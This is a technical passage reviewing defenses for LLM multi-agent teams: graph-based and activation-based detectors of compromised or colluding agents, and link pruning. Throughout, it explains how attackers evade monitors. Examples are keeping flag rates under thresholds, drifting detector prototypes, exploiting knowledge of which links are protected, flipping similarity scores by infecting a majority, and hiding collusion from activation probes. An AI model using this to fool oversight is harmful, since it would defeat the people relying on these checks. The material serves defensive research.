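A pruner of this kind removes a bad agent only if the agent lowered the score during training. Suppose a researcher, a calculator and a critic all report to a writer, who gives the team's answer. The researcher supplies facts that the others cannot check, the calculator does the sums, and the critic repeats the sums to catch mistakes. When everyone is honest, the team is right 80% of the time. It would be right 50% of the time without the researcher's link, 75% without the calculator's, and still 80% without the critic's, because the calculator makes no mistakes. The pruner has to cut one of the three links. The table shows how many points of accuracy the team would lose without each one.

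| During training | Researcher | Calculator | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents are honest | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| The critic lies in every task | 30 | 5 | −10 |
| The calculator is compromised but behaves well | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| The researcher lies in one task in ten | 22 | 4.5 | 0 |

The pruner cuts the critic's link every time, but this removes an attacker only in the second row. In the third row, the calculator can start giving false answers as soon as training ends, and the pruner has already removed the one agent that would have caught them. The critic looked redundant during training because it had nothing to correct, so a pruner that saves tokens on an honest team may remove the checks the team would need under attack.

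In the last row, the researcher is hostile from the start, but its link is too useful to prune. If it lies in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tasks and each lie ruins the answer, its link is worth $80(1-\varepsilon) - 50$ points. This is more than the critic's link, which is worth zero, as long as the researcher lies in fewer than 37.5% of tasks. A small training set may also contain no lies. If the researcher lies in one task in ten, a set of five questions contains no lie 59% of the time, and a set of ten contains none 35% of the time.

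Delayed attacks are realistic, and *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that implant malicious behavior in an agent and activate it later. Teams can also change during a run. Yang and colleagues point out that many security tests keep the setting fixed throughout, while deployed systems may add agents, reroute messages and pass on permissions as they work. A mask trained on one set of agents has no weights for agents added later.

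SafeSieve keeps scoring links after the first cut, which helps, but its scores change slowly because old contributions count as much as recent ones. Suppose three links have each contributed to 60 correct answers, and one sender then turns hostile. If the other two links contribute to the next 30 correct answers and the hostile sender's link contributes to none, that link's share of the credit falls only from 33% to 25%. Giving recent tasks more weight would lower its share faster.

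A designer could also add simulated attackers to the training runs and vary which agent is hostile. Training would then favor keeping the critic. ResMAS did something similar for random failures. But a fixed graph can only limit the average damage over the attacks in training. Removing the particular agent that turns hostile requires a decision while the team is running, as in *BlindGuard* (2025), which cuts an agent's links after a detector flags that agent.

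### Ranking links by the harm they could do

The researcher's link is the last one that a cost-saving pruner would cut and the first one that a defender should watch. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, built a method on this idea. MESA leaves the graph intact and ranks its links by how much damage a corrupted message could do, so that the operator can place a limited number of detectors where they matter most. One of its measures is the accuracy lost when a link $e$ is removed from the graph $G$:

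$$\Delta_{\text{abl}}(e) = \text{acc}(G) - \text{acc}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

A link with a value near zero is a candidate for pruning, while a high value raises the link's position in MESA's risk ranking. For a second measure, MESA keeps the link but replaces its messages with empty filler. Six more measures come from the graph itself, such as the share of shortest paths that use the link and whether another route exists. MESA ranks the links on each of the eight measures and averages the ranks with equal weight. It needs trial runs on ordinary tasks but no examples of attacks.

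Li, Domico and colleagues tested the ranking mainly on a customer-service team of five roles that decided on refunds, exchanges and repairs. They corrupted one link at a time by rewriting its messages as plausible falsehoods. The top 10% of links in MESA's ranking accounted for 33.9% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for links chosen at random and 39.6% for the best possible choice. The six graph measures alone reached only 16.9%, so most of the useful information came from the trial runs.

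A detector that compares a message with the recipient's other evidence prevented 32.2% of attacks when placed on the top 20% of links, compared with 14.0% on randomly chosen links and 34.0% on all links. False alarms also did less harm with selective placement, since accuracy on ordinary tasks was 93.3% with the top 20% covered and 90.9% with full coverage. Selective placement thus avoided most of the checking with little loss of protection, but the detector missed about two thirds of attacks even when it covered every link.

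The same experiments give a reason to be careful with pruning. Corrupting one link turned a correct decision into a wrong one about 35% of the time in a chain, but only about 10% of the time in a complete graph. In the complete graph, other messages could contradict the false one, and a pruner may treat those messages as redundant. The danger was greatest in the customer-service team, where each agent held facts the others lacked. When identical agents debated a question they could all see, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time on average. Cutting links to reduce costs is therefore safer in a debate than in a team that divides up the information.

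MESA's ranking can also guide an attacker. In teams arranged as chains, rings and stars, Li, Domico and colleagues protected the two highest-ranked links and let an attacker corrupt three. An attacker who knew the ranking but not which links were protected spoiled 9.2% of the tasks that the team would otherwise have got right. One who also knew which links were protected avoided them and spoiled 58.3%. Drawing the two protected links at random from the top four before each run lowered the 58.3% to 47.8% but raised the 9.2% to 12.8%.

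## Finding compromised agents from the graph of messages

To catch an agent that turns hostile during a run, a detector reads the messages as they arrive and scores each agent for signs of an attack. Many detectors are small neural networks that combine what each agent wrote with the pattern of who wrote to whom.

### From messages to scores

A neural network needs numbers as input, so the detector first turns each message into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. A separate text model such as SentenceBERT produces the embeddings. It has learned to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

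$$\text{sim}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. An embedding reflects a message's topic and style as well as its claim. Two answers to the same question therefore tend to have similar vectors even if one of them is false.

The detector then attaches the vectors to the communication graph. Each node carries a vector for the agent's own messages, and each link can carry one for the messages sent along it. A graph neural network updates the node vectors in layers. In layer $l$, agent $i$'s vector becomes

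$$h_i^{(l)} = \text{COMB}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}\big\{\psi(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ji}) : j \text{ writes to } i\big\}\Big)$$

Here $e_{ji}$ is the vector of the link from $j$ to $i$, and $\psi$ combines it with the sender's vector. AGGR pools the results over all senders, and COMB merges the pooled result with agent $i$'s previous vector. Training adjusts the parameters of these functions. After one layer, an agent's vector reflects its direct neighbors, and after two, it also reflects their neighbors. This context is useful because an argument for answer D is more suspicious if all the agent's neighbors argue for B.

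Mixing can also hide an attacker. Suppose four agents all read one another's messages. The three honest agents have the vector (1, 0), and the attacker has (0, 1). If a layer averages each agent's vector with the mean of its neighbors' vectors, the attacker moves to (0.5, 0.5) and the honest agents to about (0.83, 0.17). The cosine similarity between the attacker and an honest agent rises from 0 to 0.83 after one layer. Detectors therefore need a way to preserve what each agent wrote.

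In the last step, a scoring function $f$ reduces each final vector to one number, and the sigmoid function converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(h_i)}}$$

### Learning from labeled attackers

G-Safeguard, which Wang and colleagues designed, learns from runs in which the researchers know which agents are attackers. This is supervised learning. They generated the runs with teams of GPT-4o-mini agents, using graphs that contained between 20% and 100% of the possible links. For the prompt attacks, they sampled 800 combinations of a question and a graph. With $y_i = 1$ for an attacker and 0 for any other agent, training minimizes the average of

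$$-\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

An attacker given a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, while one given 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes influence training the most.

After each round, G-Safeguard scores every agent and cuts the outgoing links of those it flags. In the star-shaped team of DeepSeek-V3 agents on CSQA, the share of wrong agents reached 74% without a defense but ended at 29% with G-Safeguard, close to its starting level. On average, G-Safeguard lowered the final share of bad agents by about 21 percentage points on CSQA, 22 on MMLU, 16 under memory attacks and 13 under tool attacks. The detector was trained only on runs from GPT-4o-mini, so these results show that much of what it learned applies to other models.

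The detector can also handle teams larger than those it was trained on, because it applies the same functions at every node. Wang and colleagues trained it on teams of eight and used it, without retraining, on teams of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. After three rounds, 50.8% of agents in the 65-agent team were wrong without the guard and 11.5% with it. In the other four teams, between 23% and 27% were wrong without the guard and 3.5% or less with it.

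The results for tool attacks were much more uneven. In these tests, the attacker extracted a hostile instruction hidden in a tool's output and passed it to the other agents. The table gives the percentage of agents behaving harmfully after three rounds, first without G-Safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Chain | Tree | Star | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5 → 2.7 | 47.5 → 4.2 | 40.2 → 3.6 | 26.2 → 3.3 |
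| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 → 60.8 | 70.8 → 58.3 | 70.7 → 49.1 | 65.0 → 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.7 → 50.9 | 47.4 → 50.9 | 67.9 → 25.0 | 50.0 → 26.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.8 → 29.2 | 25.9 → 29.3 | 16.7 → 25.0 | 17.5 → 24.2 |

The guard nearly eliminated the attack for GPT-4o mini, the model that supplied its training data. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, harm increased with the guard in all four graphs. The Claude percentages are consistent with samples of about 120 agents (25 harmful agents in the chain without the guard and 35 with it), so a single increase could be noise, but all four are less likely to be. Perhaps the detector misclassified Claude's honest replies and cut off agents whose messages would have helped the others resist. The result for the DeepSeek chain is less clear, because Wang and colleagues' summary shows no change and only their detailed results show an increase.

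With Llama, between 37% and 50% of the agents were already behaving harmfully in round 0, before the guard could act.

### Learning from honest runs only

Labeled examples of attackers are hard to obtain outside the laboratory, and a detector trained on old attacks may miss new ones. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues train a detector without examples of real attacks, using artificial attackers created during training. This approach is called unsupervised because nobody labels real attackers.

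BlindGuard describes each agent with three vectors: the embedding $x_i$ of its own response, a weighted sum of its neighbors' embeddings, and the average embedding of the whole team. A small neural network $g$ combines them into one representation:

$$z_i = g\Big(x_i \,\big\|\, \textstyle\sum_{j \in N(i)} \hat{A}_{ij}\, x_j \,\big\|\, \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{k} x_k\Big)$$

The symbol $\|$ joins vectors end to end, and $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix, rescaled so that agents with many neighbors don't dominate. Keeping $x_i$ separate prevents the blurring described above. The team average helps against attackers who support one another, since such a group can look consistent locally even though its answers differ from everyone else's.

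To create stand-ins for attackers, the training procedure picks some honest agents at random and adds noise to their embeddings:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha\,\|x_i\|\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\|\epsilon_i\|}$$

The vector $\epsilon_i$ points in a random direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the noise relative to the original vector. In several hundred dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector. The similarity between the original and the noisy version is therefore about $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, or 0.78 at $\alpha = 0.8$, the value Miao and colleagues chose. Detection was worse at $\alpha = 0.03$, where the noisy vectors are almost identical to the originals, and at $\alpha = 10$, where they are so different that the network learns little from telling them apart.

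Training then pulls agents with the same label together and pushes honest and noisy agents apart. This is contrastive learning. If $P_i$ is the set of other agents with the same label as agent $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + \sum_{k \notin P_i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of $z_i$ and $z_j$, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is small if each agent is more similar to its own group than to the other. Miao and colleagues preferred this to training a classifier on the noisy examples, because a classifier might learn to recognize artificial noise and little else.

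In use, BlindGuard adds no noise. It scores each agent by its average similarity to the team, with the sign reversed:

$$s(i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

The sum includes the agent's similarity to itself, which is always 1. The higher the score, the less the agent resembles the others.

### The score in a team of four

Suppose the representations have only two dimensions. Agents A, B and C are honest and give similar answers, with vectors (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28). Agent D is compromised and has the vector (0, 1). D's similarities to A, B, C and itself are 0, 0.28, −0.28 and 1, which average 0.25, so its score is −0.25. A's similarities to itself, B, C and D are 1, 0.96, 0.96 and 0, which average 0.73, so its score is −0.73.

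Now suppose D persuades B and C, and their vectors move to (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.28, 0.96).

| Agent | Score before infection | Score after infection |
|---|---|---|
| A (honest throughout) | −0.73 | **−0.25** |
| B (infected later) | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| C (infected later) | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| D (compromised) | **−0.25** | −0.73 |

Before the infection, D has the highest score and the detector flags the right agent. Afterwards, D's view is the majority view, so the same formula gives A the highest score. Cutting A's links would silence the only agent that still disagrees with the attacker.

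The same reversal can happen in larger teams. Suppose three of eight agents are compromised, all honest agents share one vector, and all attackers share another perpendicular to it. The honest agents score −5/8 and the attackers −3/8, so the attackers correctly rank as more suspicious. If one more agent is infected, everyone scores −4/8, and after a second infection the honest agents look more suspicious than the attackers.

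Miao and colleagues intend the detector to run right after the agents' first responses, before infections can build up. Running it this early keeps the attackers in the minority if only a few agents are compromised at the start. The timing does not help if most of the team reads the same poisoned web page, or if most honest agents make the same mistake on a hard question.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

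Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad agent scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. Miao and colleagues' main tests used GPT-4o-mini teams with three compromised agents each. G-Safeguard's AUC ranged from 94% to 100% in these tests. BlindGuard's ranged from 60% to 94% and was lowest on math problems.

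G-Safeguard had the advantage of labeled training data. To see how it handled an unfamiliar attack, Miao and colleagues trained both detectors on data from the prompt-injection setting and tested them on memory attacks. The table compares the results on CSQA with those from the main tests.

| Graph | G-Safeguard, main test | G-Safeguard, unseen attack | BlindGuard, main test | BlindGuard, unseen attack |
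|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.7% | 59.6% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Tree | 93.8% | 60.4% | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Star | 96.4% | 64.0% | 76.4% | 75.6% |
| Random | 95.6% | 60.4% | 75.6% | 78.2% |

G-Safeguard lost more than 30 points in every graph, while BlindGuard stayed about the same. Both attacks led agents to argue for false answers to the same kind of question, so a detector that had learned to recognize falsehood should have worked on both. G-Safeguard had apparently learned features of the attackers' writing specific to the first attack. BlindGuard is more stable but still far from reliable, since an AUC of 75% means that it rates an honest agent as more suspicious than a compromised one in a quarter of comparisons.

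Supervised detection is therefore clearly better if the operator can collect labeled examples of the attack it expects from teams like its own. Otherwise, a detector trained on honest runs is safer, provided that most agents are honest when the operator uses it.

### Scoring individual words

An embedding of a whole response can miss a short hostile instruction inside an otherwise ordinary message. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents XG-Guard, a detector that embeds each token as well as the full text. A graph neural network adds information from each agent's neighbors, and the detector then adds the agent's original vectors back so that the mixing cannot erase them.

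XG-Guard averages all the agents' vectors to get the "theme" of the conversation and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. It does this once for whole responses and once for tokens, where an agent's score is the average distance of its tokens. After putting the two sets of scores on a common scale, it combines them:

$$s = s^{\text{sentence}} + \text{Cov}\big(s^{\text{sentence}}, s^{\text{token}}\big)\cdot s^{\text{token}}$$

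The covariance is positive if the two sets of scores tend to rank the agents the same way and negative if they tend to disagree. When it is negative, the formula reverses the token scores before adding them to the sentence scores. Pan and colleagues included this step because a few striking words can pull the token-level theme toward the attacker, which makes honest agents look unusual. The correction was essential on tool attacks in the star graph, where the AUC was 99% with the full method, 91% without the token scores and 47% with a simple average of the two levels. But it also means that when the two levels disagree, the method always follows the sentence-level ranking, even if that ranking is wrong.

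Like BlindGuard, XG-Guard trains only on honest runs. Training rewards the network for placing each agent close to the theme of its own conversation and far from the theme of another conversation chosen at random. In effect, an honest message in the wrong conversation stands in for an attacker. Pan and colleagues compared all three detectors on GPT-4o-mini teams. The ranges below cover the chain, tree, star and random graphs.

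| Attack | G-Safeguard (supervised) | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 98–100% | 75–84% | 87–91% |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 98–100% | 81–84% | 92–95% |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 98–99% | 56–74% | 97–99% |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 98–100% | 80–94% | 99–100% |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 98–100% | 76–87% | 99–100% |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 95–96% | 71–78% | 91–96% |

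XG-Guard came close to the supervised detector without any labeled attacks. It improved on BlindGuard most on GSM8K's math problems. A wrong solution uses much the same vocabulary as a right one, so the difference may lie in a few words, such as those an attacker uses to contradict the other agents.

The token scores also help explain each decision. In Pan and colleagues' examples, the highest-scoring words included "should be accepted as accurate" in a prompt attack and "find the personal details" in a tool attack. A person reviewing an alarm can check such phrases quickly. The detector sometimes highlighted punctuation too, because the text encoder stores information about the surrounding words in it. The highlights show only which words raised the score, not whether the claim was false or an attacker was behind it.

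A drop in attack success is weaker evidence of good detection than a high AUC, because cutting links almost at random can apparently lower or raise attack success by a large margin. Miao and colleagues also tested TAM, a general-purpose anomaly detector for graphs. Against memory attacks in the chain on CSQA, its AUC was only 51%, but cutting the links of the three agents it ranked highest halved the share of wrong agents, from 26.7% to 13.3%. In a similar test by Pan and colleagues, TAM's AUC was 56%, and the share of wrong agents rose from 21.3% to 38.0% after the links were cut.

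### How much the graph contributes

Several results suggest that most of the useful information is in the text. Miao and colleagues applied BlindGuard's similarity score directly to the SentenceBERT embeddings, without the trained network or link information. Averaged over the four graphs on CSQA, the AUC was 70% for prompt injection, compared with 79% for the full method, and 73% for memory attacks, compared with 75%. Part of each gap comes from the training, so the links may add even less. The links seem to matter more on some tasks, since removing the neighbor and team features lowered detection considerably on PoisonRAG.

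*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on teams of agents that solved escape-room puzzles. Each puzzle combined small tasks with known answers, so a program could label every step as right or wrong. The agents ran on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and no attacker caused their errors. With full labels, G-Safeguard, a graph network, reached an AUC of 83%. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 88% using features such as the text embedding and the number of tokens in each output. An operator with labeled data should therefore try a simple classifier before a graph network.

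*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the graph helps detection. Its graph-based detector had an AUC of only 55% in teams of three, where the agent that gave the final answer often had no neighbors, but reached 69% to 78% in teams of four to eight. A detector trained on random graphs also worked well on chains, trees and stars, while detectors trained on any of those shapes fell to between 56% and 60% on random graphs. This supports Wang and colleagues' decision to train on graphs of many densities.

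Similarity scores may be less reliable when some agents have many more contacts than others. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapted both G-Safeguard and BlindGuard to a recommendation system in which agents represent users and items. It reports that G-Safeguard reduced the contamination of user agents in every case, while BlindGuard reduced it moderately in most. This may be because the number of contacts varies widely among item agents but is fixed for users, so an item agent can look unusual just because it is popular or obscure.

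### Unusual text, error or malice

BlindGuard and XG-Guard measure how unusual an agent's text is compared with the rest of the team. This is a reasonable sign of an attack if honest agents agree with one another and attackers sound different. Both conditions failed in an example from Miao and colleagues, where agents had to calculate the chance that a student would have to hand in his homework. Some compromised agents stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts, such as whether the teacher's mood might matter, and BlindGuard missed them. It also flagged honest agents that made extra assumptions or set out their calculation in an unusual format.

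A supervised detector can learn other signals, but which ones it learns depends on what its labels mean. On CSQA and MMLU, Wang and colleagues told their "attackers" that the answer they had to defend was definitely right. They told these agents to persuade others and to conceal where the answer came from, but did not tell them to lie about whether it was correct. A network that learns to separate them from honest agents may be responding to a persuasive tone. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the labels marked honest mistakes and the same architecture learned to find those, so neither result shows that it can detect intent.

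Containment may not depend much on whether a false claim came from error or malice, since it spreads the same way. The response depends on this more, because an honest agent may accept a correction while a compromised one keeps pushing its claim. INFA-Guard, the defense by Zhou, Lu and colleagues, therefore trains its detector to distinguish attackers from the agents they have infected. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that finding the origin is the harder part. In puzzles with several errors, detectors tended to miss the first error slightly more often than similar isolated errors, while supervised methods caught the middle errors 12 points more often than isolated ones.

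Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when a whole team misbehaves without a planted attacker. They used Agent-SafetyBench, a set of tasks that can lead agents into unsafe actions, and had a judge model label each run safe or unsafe. The table shows these results alongside those for planted attackers on CSQA.

| Detector | AUC, planted attackers | AUC, unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, trained on other data | 33.1% | 51.2% |
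| G-Safeguard, retrained on similar data | 83.5% | 69.5% |
| BlindGuard | 78.8% | 45.6% |
| XG-Guard | 88.0% | 48.5% |

The unsupervised detectors did well on planted attackers but no better than chance on the unsafe runs. Yu, Jiang and colleagues explain that the agents in an unsafe team "drift together", so none of them stands out. The test is somewhat unfair to BlindGuard and XG-Guard, which were designed to compare agents within a team rather than to judge whole runs. The labels are also uncertain, since a second check by GPT-5 showed only moderate agreement with them. But real teams can fail this way, and a detector that looks for an agent unlike the others cannot detect such failures.

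A detector can fail even on planted attackers when the agents run on a different model. XG-Guard's AUC on PoisonRAG was close to 100% in Pan and colleagues' tests, but 39.6% when the agents ran on GPT-5 mini. G-Safeguard reached 92.2% in that same setting after retraining. Retraining requires labeled messages from teams like the one to be protected, and companies may not want to share theirs. FGLGuard, a detector by Yu, Jiang and colleagues, lets several organizations train one network together by exchanging only its parameters. On the unsafe runs it reached 72.6%, slightly more than G-Safeguard did after training on the pooled data.

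None of these methods has much to detect when an attacker's messages read like an honest agent's. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For stealthy attacks on agents that communicate in synchronized rounds, its detector scored 0.22 higher in F1 than graph-based detectors. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed attackers and false alarms.

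## Finding compromised agents from attention and activations

A fluent message can mislead an agent without containing any command or odd wording for a text-based detector to find. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent has to say whether hertz measure pitch. One planted passage nudges it toward the wrong answer by explaining that frequency matters but that pitch perception is "not solely defined by frequency in hertz".

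The text may reveal even less when several agents secretly work together. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) simulated committees in which some members had private instructions to push a bad option. In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. A classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of the attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Some defenders therefore examine the model's attention and activations.

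### Attention and activations

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called its activation or hidden state. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the result. Attention shows which tokens the model draws information from, and activations hold what it has computed so far. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

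### How A-Trust scores a message

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, a method that uses attention to check messages before delivery. It rates each message on six dimensions inspired by the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. The table shows how well A-Trust recognized violations in the researchers' own dataset of more than 20,000 messages, each violating one dimension or none.

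| Dimension | Typical violation | Violations flagged | Other messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Off-topic content | 99% | 2% |
| Clarity | Vague or wordy phrasing | 98% | 9% |
| Language quality | Bad grammar or spelling | 95% | 6% |
| Logical consistency | Contradictions | 95% | 9% |
| Bias | Prejudice or favoritism | 93% | 10% |
| Factual accuracy | False claims | 91% | 33% |

A-Trust does not look inside the agent that wrote the message. It gives the message to a separate reader model, normally Llama 3.1 8B, along with the task, an ordinary agent's role description and the earlier messages. For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $\alpha_i$ be the weight that the last token assigns to the $i$-th of the message's $n$ tokens. A-Trust takes the geometric mean of these weights:

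$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}(M) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^{l,h}\Big)^{1/n}$$

If a three-token message receives weights of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.02, the result is 0.02. Averaging each head's values over all layers leaves 32 numbers per message. For each of the six dimensions, a logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of a violation. A-Trust blocks the message if any probability exceeds its threshold.

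Part of the signal may come from message length. Because the weights add up to at most 1, the geometric mean for a message of $n$ tokens cannot exceed $1/n$, so short messages can reach higher values. In the examples He and colleagues give, the false claim is four words long and the harmless message is a long explanation.

A-Trust is weakest at judging factual accuracy, the dimension that matters most against an agent that lies fluently. When the factual score falls in an uncertain range, A-Trust uses another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check the message with a web search, so its protection against plausible falsehoods comes only partly from attention.

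### What A-Trust achieved

He and colleagues tested A-Trust on physics, math, coding and general reasoning questions, mostly with teams of four to six agents. It flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages. Asking a language model to rate the same six dimensions caught 50% to 68% and took 11.7 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 for A-Trust. But A-Trust's regressions were trained on thousands of labeled examples, while the prompted model was not. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison.

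For three of the four attacks, the attack success rate is the team's error rate, which includes mistakes the attack didn't cause. Without a defense, these attacks raised the error rate by 13 to 40 points, depending on the task and graph. With A-Trust, they raised it by 3 to 11 points. The fourth attack intercepted messages and rewrote them to make the team refuse its task. A-Trust reduced its success rate from 74–95% to 14–25%. He and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than 2%, but their detailed results show losses of 0.8 to 4.1 points.

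A-Trust evaluates each message separately, so it does not need an honest majority. With three of four agents compromised, it still caught 76% to 84% of malicious messages on the physics questions. BlindGuard's similarity score would flag the honest agent in that case.

The system also records the time, scores and violations of every message each agent sends. In one test, it removed any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. This rule removed all the attackers and no honest agents. However, an attacker can easily stay below such a high limit by mixing hostile messages with honest ones. Suppose A-Trust flags 85% of an agent's hostile messages and 8% of its honest ones. If the agent attacks in every second message, about 47% of its messages are flagged, and it remains in the team.

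A-Trust worked on attacks and questions that it had not seen in training. Its regressions were trained on artificial violations, and the training data included neither the four attacks nor any of the physics questions in the test set. Without retraining, the regressions also caught 79% to 89% of malicious messages when the agents ran on GPT-4o.

He and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defense. They argue that an attacker could not tune messages against A-Trust without access to its scores. But the reader model is free to download and they shared their dataset, so an attacker could probably build a close copy and tune messages against that.

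### Comparing activations with those of honest agents

AcMAS, a detector Xu and colleagues presented in July 2026, uses the agents' own activations. It takes the vector $h_i$ from the model's final layer at the last token of agent $i$'s response. This vector can reflect the whole context because attention passes information from all the earlier tokens to the last one. In one test, the final layer gave clearly better detection than middle or early layers.

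AcMAS has no neural network of its own to train. It collects responses from about 100 honest runs, scales their vectors to length 1 and averages them into a prototype $\mu$. An agent's score is its distance from this prototype:

$$\delta_i = 1 - \frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|} \cdot \mu$$

By default, AcMAS flags an agent if its score exceeds 0.12. Honest runs are enough to compute the prototype, but Xu and colleagues needed labeled attacks to choose the threshold. In teams that work in rounds, AcMAS updates the prototype after each round, giving 70% of the weight to the old version and 30% to the average of the agents it has not flagged. An attacker who stays just under the threshold could gradually shift the prototype. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

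### Reading the AcMAS results

Besides AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, Xu and colleagues report four measures:

- Precision is the share of flagged agents that are really compromised.
- Recall is the share of compromised agents that the detector flags.
- F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest agents that the detector flags.

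The table shows results for hidden prompt injections on CSQA, with all agents running on the open model gpt-oss-20b. Agents in synchronous teams work in rounds, while each agent in an asynchronous team acts when a task reaches it.

| Team | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | AcMAS | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4% | 99% |
| Synchronous | G-Safeguard | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 20% | 94% |
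| Synchronous | BlindGuard | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 30% | 82% |
| Asynchronous | AcMAS | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 5% | 99% |
| Asynchronous | G-Safeguard | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 45% | 71% |
| Asynchronous | BlindGuard | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 52% | 55% |

AcMAS did about as well on math problems, a tool attack and two memory attacks, with F1 between 0.92 and 0.95. The graph-based detectors got much worse in asynchronous teams because they rely on a regular exchange of messages. AcMAS checks each response separately, so the order of work hardly affects it.

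Precision would be lower in a system where attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses come from compromised agents. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 4%, AcMAS would raise about 50 alarms, of which 9 or 10 would be correct.

### New tasks, models and attacks

AcMAS failed when the task changed. With a prototype built from honest CSQA runs, it flagged every honest agent in the tool and memory tests. Xu and colleagues then added honest runs from the new task to the 100 CSQA runs. The table shows the false positive rate after each addition.

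| Honest runs added | Tool task (InjecAgent) | Memory task (PoisonRAG) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the old prototype with a new one, which they say takes 50 to 100 runs to compute. This takes little computation overall if the task rarely changes, but an agent that switches between many kinds of work would need a prototype that covers all of them.

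The method also worked on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-30B, where over 97% of its decisions were correct. Each model had its own prototype, so the procedure can be repeated for other models, but these results don't show that a finished detector transfers between them. Xu and colleagues did not test teams that mix models.

The evidence on unfamiliar attacks is indirect. The best thresholds for the five test sets lay between 0.10 and 0.14, so a threshold chosen for one attack might work for another. However, the researchers had examples of each attack when they calibrated the detector. Attackers who know about a monitor may be harder to catch. Mohsin and Rahman told colluding agents that a monitor was reading their internal states and asked them to evade it. With the threshold unchanged, one of Mohsin and Rahman's activation detectors caught 55% of attempts, down from 87%.

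### Detecting an instruction or a decision

An agent's activations depend on its prompt as well as on what it decides to do. In Xu and colleagues' memory tests, the attackers were prompted to answer from the supplied passages and convince the others, while the honest agents were prompted to discuss the question. AcMAS might detect this difference in prompts even if an agent ignored the hostile part of its prompt.

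Mohsin and Rahman tested this possibility with committees of Qwen3-14B agents. They gave some agents the instruction to collude, plus a note that they had decided to refuse. Other agents had a private instruction to cooperate honestly. The code for AcMAS was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step from the description. It flagged the following shares of each group:

| Agent | Flagged |
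|---|---|
| Told to collude, without the refusal note | 88% |
| Told to collude, but refused | 85% |
| Told to cooperate honestly in private | 76% |
| No extra instruction | 19% |

The rebuilt detector mostly flagged agents that had an extra instruction, whether or not they followed it. It can still help reveal a planted hostile instruction, but a system that removes every flagged agent will also remove those that resisted the instruction. The 76% in the third row is a greater problem for teams of specialists, where agents have different instructions for legitimate reasons. These results come from a different task and a reconstruction without AcMAS's updates after each round, so the original may do better.

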